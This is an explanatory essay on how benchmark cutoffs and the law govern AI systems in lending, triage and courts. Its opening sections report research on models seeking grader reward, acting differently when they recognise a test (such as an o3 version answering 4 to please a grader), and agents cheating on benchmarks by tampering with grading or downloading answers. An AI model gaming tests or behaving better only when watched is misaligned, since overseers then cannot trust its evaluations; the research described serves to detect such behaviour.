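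Reward-seeking is hard to measure, because a model that pursues the intended task and one that pursues the grader's approval act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents said that graders reward one style of programming while the company's leaders prefer another. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

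grader gap = share using style 1 when the grader favours it − share using style 1 when the leaders favour it.

If the first copy used style 1 in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model indifferent to both would have a gap of about zero. Using two opposed authorities rules out some simpler explanations, such as the documents just making one style more prominent.

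The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow with training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, stayed small. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The late version's promise-keeping depended heavily on whether its documents had described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task. The early version's depended on this much less.

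The method passed a check on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards. That model had a grader gap of 86 points on one programming style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But the main result comes from one training run of one model, not the version that OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, written during a training course, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, or at least not enough for this method to detect.

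The difference may come from how varied the training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, whereas a trick specific to one kind doesn't help on the others. Nobody has yet shown that this explains why o3 and Olmo 3 differed. If it does, it is a problem for institutions, because developers also use varied training to make models useful for many jobs.

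### Behaving differently in a test

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues give a small example from a late stage of o3's training. A user asked for a random odd number, and a stray note in the input mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

AI companies report related evidence in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor reading the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. The card for Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracks whether its environment can be exploited for reward, which can affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also cite OpenAI's card for a preview of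 GPT-5.6, among other documents, as evidence of models reasoning about what the grader wants without any prompting. None of these findings directly measures how much better a model behaves in tests than at work, and awareness of a grader in 5 percent of training episodes would be compatible with quite reliable behaviour in most of them.

Ordinary software can also behave differently during a test. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. Engineers programmed this deliberately, but a regulator who tests an AI system may face the same gap between tested and normal behaviour without anyone having planned it.

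If a system can tell when a doctor is checking, it would undermine a trial in which doctors review every decision at first and only a sample later, because most of the evidence would come from the period when the system behaves best. Reviewers can reduce the risk by sampling real requests after the system has answered them, so that it gets no sign of which ones they will check. Keeping exam questions secret doesn't give the same protection if the system can recognise the exam's format.

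### The mortgage cutoff at 620

American mortgage lending provides evidence of how a cutoff affects the people who rely on it. A FICO score summarises a borrower's credit history as a number between 300 and 850. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, issued guidelines that made 620 an important cutoff.

Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, studied subprime loans that lenders had sold to investors and for which borrowers had given little proof of income. Loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 defaulted around 10 to 25 percent more often than loans to those just below it, even though a higher score should mean a slightly safer borrower. They attributed this to lenders being able to sell loans above 620 more easily. A lender who expected to pass the risk on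 to an investor had less reason to check what the score left out, such as whether the borrower's job was secure.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, proposed instead that lenders had adopted 620 from the guidelines as a rule for how carefully to examine an applicant. Careful checks cost money and are most worthwhile for risky applicants, so lenders made them below the cutoff and skipped them above it. On this account, loans just below 620 performed better than those just above because lenders had checked the applicants carefully. Bubb and Kaufman found that lending and defaults could jump at 620 even where the share of loans sold to investors did not, which fits their explanation better than the other one.

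Neither explanation requires borrowers to have manipulated their scores. Even if the scores stayed accurate, the cutoff would still have changed how lenders sought or used other information about borrowers. The same could easily happen at a hospital with a cutoff of 90. Staff might examine a triage system that scored 89 in detail before making an exception for it, but install one that scored 91 without further checks.

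The explanations point to different remedies. If lenders were careless because investors bore the losses, an institution should make whoever approves or sells an AI system pay for its mistakes. If lenders were only saving effort where they expected less risk, making them bear the losses would not remove the jump, and some jump may be sensible. In that case the hospital should examine systems just above the cutoff the same way as systems just below it, at least until it knows the score is accurate to within a point or two.

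### Secret questions and outside testers

Examination boards have long kept their test questions secret, and this also prevents some of the problems with AI benchmarks. A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, and an agent can't find their answers online. Developers can still practise the same kind of question, though, because they only need to know the format.

Keeping a test secret also hides its mistakes. The auditors who found flawed medical tasks could do so because they had access to the tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators, who keep some or all of their testing methods secret. An institution that uses a secret test has to trust that someone competent has checked the answers and that the organisation holding the test has no stake in who passes.

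Replacing the questions regularly keeps old answers from helping. But the new questions may be harder, as they were on the rebuilt ImageNet test, so an institution has to work out the cutoff again each time.

Independent testing works best against selective reporting. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company may test at once, for example to three. A regulator could enforce such rules more easily than a website that depends on companies' cooperation. But an independent tester who runs a benchmark with a faulty checker will get the same inflated score as the vendor. To catch reward hacking, the tester has to examine how the system reached its answers as well as score them.

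Testers can then repair the weaknesses they find, with mixed success. BenchJack's creators paired it with a repair program, and within three rounds the share of tasks open to cheating fell below 10 percent on four benchmarks. On others, including SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack found ways around the repairs because the original design let agents interfere with their own grading. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that blocked the route an agent had used but left a readable copy of the protected file elsewhere, which they discovered only by letting agents attempt the repaired task again. Developers sometimes make repairs themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks its developer used were open to cheating, and that the developer repaired them before reporting scores.

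An institution might prefer to test directly for cheating. *CheatBench* (2026) gives agents planted opportunities to cheat and finds that current agents commonly take them. It warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take those particular opportunities. If institutions required a low score, that score would become a gating metric too.

### What survives the pressure

Rankings can hold up even when scores don't. The ImageNet models kept almost the same order on new photographs, but their developers had all competed on the same test for years and may have tuned their models to a similar degree. When only some developers practise, or only some can test 27 versions in private, the order changes too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt showed that equal practice can restore it. A reliable ranking would help a hospital choose between two systems, but it wouldn't make a cutoff reliable,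 because a cutoff depends on the score itself.

A better reply is that working toward a score can produce real skill. If a court tests a program on counting filing deadlines, using a random sample of the court's own records, a vendor who trains the program hard for the test will probably get one that counts deadlines well. Teachers make the same argument for teaching to a good exam. The argument holds as long as doing the work is the easiest way to pass, and testers can sometimes make it so. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, agents had to reconstruct the description of an industrial robot from its parts. Three models had passed by downloading the published description. After the testers blocked internet access, the same models made nine attempts in total, and one passed by doing the geometry.

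The developers of IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, could still aim for the cutoffs in its trial. But the trial tested frozen software on new patients, so the only practical way to reach the cutoffs was to build a system that detected the disease.

For most jobs, the test covers only part of the work, and pressure to raise the score can draw effort away from the rest. A triage benchmark made of complete written histories doesn't measure whether a system asks patients what else is wrong. A vendor with a cutoff to reach and a fixed budget will spend that budget on diagnosing from complete histories, and may sell the hospital a system that asks fewer questions than it would have without the cutoff.

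## What the law requires of automated decisions in credit and courts

Even if a benchmark score remained valid under pressure to raise it, a high score might not make it lawful for a system to refuse loans or decide cases. American hiring law at least begins with whether a test predicts job performance. The rules on lending and courts often deal more with who made a decision, whether the person affected can learn the reasons, and whether they can contest it. Making a system more accurate may do nothing to meet those requirements.

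### When a credit score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing a loan can count as such a decision. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant have a person review the decision, give their own view and contest the result.

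These requirements apply regardless of how well the system performs. Article 22 would cover a program even if it predicted every default correctly, and it would not cover a loan officer's decision even if the officer had guessed.

Lenders could once easily avoid Article 22, because one company could produce the score and another could make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ended this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused an applicant after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions.

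The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly", but the clearest case is a lender that refuses every applicant below a fixed score. A more accurate score can increase the agency's legal duties, since lenders have more reason to rely on it.

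In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business (C-203/22), the Court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A telephone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving them the formula would not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a lender could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

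### Why a lender can't just write "your score was too low"

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The regulation that implements the Act requires the lender to name the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender that uses a cutoff can't simply state that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score.

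The official commentary on the regulation describes one way to find them. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. In this invented example, the cutoff is 195 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 55 | 70 | 15 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 45 | 25 |
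| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Income relative to debts | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Total** | **155** | **200** | **45** |

The lender would cite late payments and heavy use of existing credit. The applicant could then pay down a card, or might find that the late payments belong to someone else with the same name. With a more accurate model, the lender would wrongly refuse fewer people, but those it still refused would need the reasons just as much.

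The arithmetic is easy here because the points add up. In a model where the effect of income depends on several other factors, there is no single correct way to divide the shortfall among them. A language model can also write a convincing reason that had no influence on its decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, advised lenders in 2022 that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that they may not use a model that leaves them unable to do so.

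The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, not from guidance. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to remove disparate-impact liability from the regulation would not change that duty.

### What bank supervisors expect of a model

Bank supervisors look more directly at whether a model works. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 model-risk guidance and rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance covers how banks should develop, validate, monitor and govern models, according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). It also covers the validation of models bought from vendors, so a bank shouldn't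 rely on a vendor's benchmark result alone.

A bank could meet much of this guidance with good evidence of accuracy from its own borrowers, provided it kept checking that accuracy. But the guidance contains no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*SR 26-2*, 2026).

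The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A large bank that approves loans with a language model therefore lacks the specific guidance it would have for a conventional machine-learning model, even though language models are probably harder to validate. With either kind of model, the bank must still tell applicants why they were refused.

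### The EU AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems with certain high-risk uses. Its *Annex III* lists evaluating people's creditworthiness, triaging emergency patients, and helping a court to interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also lists similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The classification depends on what a system is for, so a high benchmark score doesn't move it into a lower category.

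The European Commission's examples follow the same logic as the SCHUFA judgment. Its *Essential Services* classifies a credit agency's scoring system as high-risk even if another company uses the score to make the decision. Its *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies systems that draft judgments as high-risk, even for small claims, but not systems that transcribe hearings or assign cases by workload. A tool that sorts incoming claims by type can also be exempt from the high-risk duties, unless it recommends whether a claim is admissible based on more than technical checks.

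These duties would therefore probably not apply to a program that calculates filing deadlines and leaves a judge to decide whether to excuse a late filing. Benchmark scores are also easiest to trust for this kind of system.

A high-risk system has to go through a conformity assessment before it reaches the market, in which the provider shows that it meets the Act's requirements. Most of them concern things that a benchmark score can't show:

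| Requirement | What the provider has to do | Does a benchmark score help? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test it against thresholds set beforehand | Partly |
| Data governance | Use relevant, representative data and check it for bias | Hardly |
| Documentation and logging | Keep a technical file, and make the system record events automatically | No |
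| Information for users | Explain the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | Partly |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it | No |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, perform consistently and resist tampering | Yes, for accuracy |

The Act requires a kind of cutoff, but only as part of one requirement among several. It sets no percentage for credit, triage or courts, so the provider must choose a threshold suited to the system's purpose. For these three uses, the provider can normally also carry out the conformity assessment itself. The company selling the system therefore both sets the threshold and judges whether the system meets it, at least until a regulator investigates.

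The organisation that uses the system also has duties. Access Now, a digital-rights group, lists correct use, human oversight and monitoring among them. A bank can't meet these duties by pointing to the vendor's assessment, because they concern what its own staff do.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties were postponed partly because technical standards were delayed, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, which can include medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

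Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and leaves its design alone may never have to comply. This gives the lender a reason to keep an old model when a better one is available. Systems intended for courts and other public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

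### A correct ruling that a machine might have made

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a dispute over school fees in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ordered that they stay at the private school, and later that the order take effect while the father tried to appeal. The father's lawyers found eleven discrepancies in the later judgment, including wrong citations, quotations that belonged to other cases, and a case called *Lubbe v Volkswagon* that does not exist.

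All three appeal judges upheld the order on 31 July 2026. Two declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Ingrid Opperman, thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it.

Opperman looked at practice in the UK, Canada, Australia and the United States. Courts there seem to accept AI for research, summaries, editing and help with drafting if the judge checks the output and stays responsible for the judgment. She found no case of a court there accepting AI as the decision-maker. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that this infringed the father's right under section 34 of South Africa's constitution to a fair public hearing before a court.

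She had also reviewed the dispute afresh and agreed that the children should stay. On her reasoning, a machine's ruling would have violated the father's rights even though the result was correct. A court couldn't answer that objection by showing that its system decides 99 percent of cases correctly. Her remarks have limited authority because they are one judge's view, and the court did not find that the situation she described had occurred.

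Some of Opperman's reasons would also be weaker against a better system. She writes that invented cases are not law because nobody can find and check them, and that a judge has to explain the judgment to the parties and the public. An AI system that cited only real cases and set out its reasoning clearly could largely meet these requirements. The war-crimes experiment on sympathy also suggests that human judges don't always reveal what influenced them. But Opperman also relies on the judge's oath and the right to be heard by a court, and a more accurate system would not satisfy either.

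India's Supreme Court had taken a different approach earlier that month, in a judgment that Opperman quotes. It held that a ruling based on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the precedents affected the outcome. It added that this did not affect the rightful use of AI. A system that never invented a precedent could comply with this rule, but a ruling that contained a fake one would be invalid however low the system's average rate of invention.

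A ban on delegating decisions is also hard to enforce. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* points out that the father's lawyers discovered the errors in *FJL v TGO* by checking the citations themselves. If the acting judge had used a more accurate system, they might have found nothing. As AI improves, courts will have to depend more on judges admitting how they used it.

Some judges already use AI. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that a British tax judge disclosed using it in a procedural matter with no hearing and no witnesses to assess. Quebec's courts are stricter. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) reports that their new guidelines let judges use AI to revise or translate text they have written, but not to analyse facts, reach a decision or draft the reasons. A judge who followed these guidelines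 couldn't use AI for a first draft, however well it performed.

### What the parties can agree to in arbitration

Arbitration is different because the parties agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute, so they also have some control over how the arbitrator works. The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 that relies on this consent. Both sides have to opt in, and a human arbitrator finalises the award. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) explains that the system handles only low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses.

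These limits also make the system easier to test. Nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying, so old case files can closely resemble the real work. If the system gets an argument wrong, the party that made it has a good chance of noticing when checking the system's summary. A mistake in the legal reasoning comes later, though, and only the human arbitrator can catch it before the award is final.

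Milo, a South African lawyer, compares this with a 1999 arbitration. As a trainee, Milo wrote the first draft of the award for the arbitrator, and the losing company went to court when it found out. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work. The test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". By that test, an arbitrator may start from an AI draft if the parties agreed to it, but may not simply sign it. The Canadian award set aside for overreliance on AI seems to have failed a similar test.

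Milo thinks that properly informed parties can always agree to give AI a larger role. American law leaves a good deal of room for this. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not for legal error. Even a mistaken award can bind the parties, because they agreed to accept the arbitrator's decision. But consent doesn't remove every restriction. French law, for example, requires the arbitrator in a domestic arbitration to be a natural person.

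Consent also means more between two building companies than between a bank and someone who urgently needs a loan. A construction firm can refuse the AI arbitrator and have a human hear the case, while a loan applicant may find that every lender uses the same kind of system. Under the GDPR, consent has to be freely given, which is doubtful if the alternative is no loan, and even valid consent doesn't remove the right to human review. The American duty to give reasons has no exception for applicants who agree to an automated decision, and the AI Act's high-risk duties still apply when both sides of a dispute opt in.

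### Where statistical evidence does earn a permission

Accuracy is one of several conditions in the AI Act, while Article 22 and Opperman's reading of section 34 restrict automated decisions regardless of their accuracy. The non-binding American model-risk guidance comes closer to making performance sufficient, but it also covers governance and controls.

The clearest exception is a provision on age in the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders generally may not treat applicants differently because of their age, but a lender may use age as a predictive factor if its scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The lender must build the system from data on real applicants, both creditworthy and uncreditworthy, and validate it by accepted statistical methods. The lender therefore gains this permission by showing that its system works.

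A lender allowed to use age in its credit scoring system must revalidate the system periodically and adjust it if its predictions get worse. It may never count age against an applicant who is 62 or older. The permission covers only the use of age in the score, so the lender must still give a reason when it refuses someone.

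## Whether greater accuracy gives a right to decide

Legislatures can change the rules on automated decisions, so it matters whether they would have good reason to. Premise 6 of the cutoff argument is that competence is enough for authority. To test it alone, suppose premises 1 to 5 are true of an AI judge. A state's courts decide 10,000 contract disputes a year, and human judges get 8 percent of them wrong. The AI would get 2 percent wrong, a lower error rate than any human judge's, and everyone knows these figures are correct.

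### The case that accuracy is enough

If the state keeps its human judges, 600 more people and companies a year will lose cases they should have won. Anyone who defends keeping them has to explain to those 600 what they get in return.

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that courts should judge an AI by its results and ignore how it reaches them. Volokh proposes a Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the work without knowing which came from the program. The program only has to match the human average, because it would replace average judges. For rulings on law, the panelists decide whether each opinion persuades them that its result is right. For rulings on facts, the program and the humans study recorded testimony from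 cases where the truth is known, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later.

A program that passes could start by drafting opinions for a human judge to check. If judges almost never had to change the drafts, Volokh would let it decide cases. Law firms do much the same when partners review a junior lawyer's work for years, then make the lawyer a partner and stop checking the work.

Ten tasks would be too few, since a weak program could pass by luck. A court could fix that by adding cases, but persuasion is a harder problem, because a very good advocate can persuade people of the wrong result. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting advocates, and that it makes little sense to tell a judge "you keep persuading me that you are right, but you are bad at judging". A court could check for this by having the program write an opinion for each result and showing each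 opinion to a separate panel. If both panels were convinced, the test would be measuring advocacy. The imagined AI judge avoids this problem because everyone already knows it is accurate.

Evidence that formulas can predict better than experts is much older than language models. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed predictions by clinicians and by statistical rules, and argued that the rules would generally do better. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) collects later examples from criminal justice. In one study of domestic violence cases, releasing defendants according to an algorithm instead of a judge's decision would have cut the share who reoffended from 20 to 10 percent. Two studies of probation officers found that risk tools became less accurate when officers overrode them. Meehl accepted that some overrides are justified, such as ignoring a formula's prediction that a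 professor will go to the cinema tonight if you know the professor has just broken a leg. But professionals seem to see such exceptions too often.

This evidence mostly concerns predictions, though, such as whether someone will reoffend. Whether a contract term is unfair is a different kind of question, and Huq thought in 2020 that machines were unsuited to decisions with an ethical element. GPT-5's consistency in the car-accident experiment seems to weaken that view where the law is settled, but it doesn't show that a machine can make value choices well.

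The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority could explain why accuracy would give people a duty to obey. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. The main part of the answer is the normal justification thesis, which *The Service Conception* sets out. An authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have when they follow its orders than when they don't. Suppose two neighbours disagree about where their boundary runs. Each has a reason to stay off the other's land, but each is sure the disputed strip is theirs. If both follow the AI judge's ruling, they will more often do what they already had reason to do.

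But the thesis compares following an authority with not following it. The human judge, who is wrong only 8 percent of the time, also does better than two quarrelling neighbours, and so may also satisfy the thesis. If one neighbour obeyed the human judge and the other obeyed the AI, they would still be quarrelling. The AI's extra accuracy is a reason to prefer it, but somebody still has to choose which judge both neighbours must obey.

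### Knowing best and being in charge

The political philosopher David Estlund thinks expertise does not by itself give someone authority. The economist Bryan Caplan had argued that voters hold irrational beliefs about economics and defended giving experts more power. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right gave people the right to rule, we could decide whether Catholics should rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was true. Estlund thinks expertise can justify political authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken about other things, could accept the claim to expertise.

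Courts already work on Estlund's principle. The country's best contract scholar might decide a case better than the judge who has it, but nobody has to obey the scholar. In the United States, judges are appointed or elected and are rarely tested. Even where candidates for the bench sit competitive exams, the one with the top mark becomes a judge only when the state appoints them. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) explains that German constitutional law is especially strict about this. Public officials must owe their office to a government that owes its own to parliament, which the voters elect. The state can make exceptions and delegate powers to a private body, but it has to justify them, and superior expertise is one possible justification.

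Caplan answered in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Thomas Mulligan adds that Estlund's objection would defeat democracy too, since reasonable people can also object to majority rule. Even if the objection does prove too much, that would not give the contract scholar the right to decide anyone's case.

The AI judge is also in a stronger position than Caplan's economists, because it applies laws that elected representatives made and, in this thought experiment, everybody accepts that it is accurate. *Authority and Expertise* argues that experts lack general authority over a society if its citizens can't reliably identify them or don't agree on who they are. A public record of correct rulings would help, because people can check it without being able to do the work themselves. It would help much less where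 people disagree about which rulings were correct.

Raz limits his own theory with the independence condition, under which authority is legitimate only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. An AI might choose better spouses than people do, but most of us have good reason to choose for ourselves, even if we choose worse. The condition protects few people in a contract dispute, because those who reach court have already failed to settle it themselves. It may protect communities more, since people might reasonably want to decide together how much mercy their courts should show, even if a machine would decide somewhat better. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

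People may value having a say mainly because it gets them the results they want. Engel describes an experiment in which participants paid a tax on their earnings that went to organisations on a list. They were willing to give up more money for a system that gave them more influence over which organisations received the tax. But most of them believed, correctly, that other participants would choose according to their own preferences, so they seem to have wanted influence in order to direct the money. This slightly supports the view that greater accuracy gives a right to decide, although choosing a good cause is not much like accepting a judge.

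Premise 6 is therefore false if taken literally, because being the best at judging cases doesn't give anyone the authority to decide them. It could still be true that accuracy gives a legislature or another legitimate body enough reason to appoint the AI. Volokh relies on this weaker claim, since his proposal would need constitutional changes with broad public support before AI judges could replace most human ones. The weaker claim doesn't settle whether the appointment would wrong the people whose cases the AI decides.

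Greater accuracy also doesn't settle who would control the AI. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) defines the legitimacy question as why the people who control an automated system are entitled to make its decisions. If a legislature appoints an AI judge that a company can update overnight, it has given the company some of a court's power.

### Reasons, and a chance to answer

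In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects even to an AI judge that never makes a mistake. Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would have written, purely from patterns in earlier texts. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster can only point to those patterns, which explain how it reached the ruling but not why he owes the money. A human judge who answered "because I missed lunch" would fail Tom in the same way, even if the answer were true. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a valid legal decision needs the right reasons as well as the right result, and that AI systems can't provide those reasons because they work by correlation.

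Volokh would say that a written opinion gives Tom his reasons, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Human judges can't always tell why they believed one witness over another either, and they write explanations afterwards that they hope will persuade. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said in his lecture on AI judges that the gap between stated and real reasons is an obstacle to using AI. But he also described a similar gap between how human judges decide cases and how they justify their decisions in public.

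The disagreement is about whether the reasons in an opinion have to be the ones that produced the ruling. A court can partly test whether an AI's stated reasons produced its ruling. If the opinion says that Tom owes the money because he signed the contract, the court can run the case again with the signature removed. If Tom still has to pay, the signature was probably not the real reason. Nobody can do this with a human judge, who would remember the first case.

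Passing such tests would not satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi, because the system's rulings would still only correlate with the legal reasons, however perfectly. But 600 wrong judgments a year is a lot to accept for the sake of a difference that Tom could never detect in any ruling.

Tom also needs a chance to answer. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. An AI judge could send the parties a draft ruling, invite them to point out mistakes, and reply to each one. Few human judges have time for that, so an AI judge might give the parties a better chance to answer.

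### Who answers for the mistakes

The AI judge would still get 200 cases a year wrong, and it has no career that those mistakes could harm. A human judge who signs a wrong ruling may face reversal, public criticism or, in bad cases, removal, although the person who lost can rarely sue the judge because American judges are generally immune from claims over their rulings.

Volokh treats a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to good rulings, so in his view an AI that rules better without them loses nothing. That is a good reply about preventing mistakes, but after a mistake people also want someone to listen to them, admit that the ruling was wrong and put it right. The program can't do that in any sense that would satisfy them, but the people who installed it can. A legislature could name an official to investigate complaints, publish the error rate and pay compensation. Judges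 have immunity partly so that fear of lawsuits won't sway their decisions. That reason doesn't apply to software, so the state could compensate the AI's victims more generously than it does victims of human judges.

Requiring a human to sign every ruling can still leave most of the decision to the machine, while the human takes the blame. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a similar plan in Nevada for unemployment benefits. An AI tool would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a decision, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agreed would sign and issue it. Disagreeing would be much harder, because the referee would have to revise the decision and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy.

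Responsibility matters most in cases that could reasonably go either way. Neither result is a mistake in these cases, so the AI's accuracy gives it no advantage. Posner said of such close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Huq looked for a general moral argument for a right to a human decision and didn't find one that worked, though some people think an AI judge would wrong the parties simply by not being human.

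One argument is that people keep their dignity when a person hears them. Huq replies that it can be humiliating to have a stranger size you up in a few minutes, in public, and that a machine that passes no personal judgment might be kinder. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese adds in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that customers who have used eBay's automated dispute tool are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human may fade as people get used to machines. Volokh gives the precedent of in vitro fertilisation, whose approval in American polls rose from 26 percent in 1969 to 60 percent in 1978. But Stone and Mittelstadt warn against confusing public acceptance with legitimacy, and the public might still be wrong about AI judges even if it stopped objecting to them.

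A better argument for human review is that a person can notice what a machine missed. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq answers that a right to human review would also help people whom the machine had correctly refused. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. If reviewers reverse 80 percent of the wrong refusals and 10 percent of the right ones, they correct 40 mistakes but make 95 new ones.

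Counting mistakes this way treats them all as equally bad, which a housing office shouldn't do. If wrongly refusing someone a home is more than about 2.4 times as bad as wrongly granting one, the reviews do more good than harm. The office could also allow a review only when the applicant has new evidence. That would have helped Taylor and given a human reviewer fewer chances to overturn correct refusals.

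Another argument is that a machine treats people as statistics. Suppose that 98 of every 100 people at a concert climbed the fence without paying. A court that ruled against everyone there would be right 98 percent of the time, as often as the AI judge. But each ruling would be the same whether or not the person had bought a ticket, so nobody would have a reason to buy one. Huq accepts that such rulings fail to deter, but regards deterrence as the state's concern and not the individual's, though the two people who paid might consider it theirs too. Huq's stronger reply is that a machine can consider evidence about the individual just as a human can. An AI judge therefore needs to do so, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't show that it does.

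Huq also considers the concerns that automated decisions make it cheaper for a state to use its powers, so it may use them more, and that they leave less room than human judgment does for the law to develop. Huq takes these concerns seriously but thinks governments should address them by designing institutions well, because individual rights to a human decision will do little to limit a powerful state.

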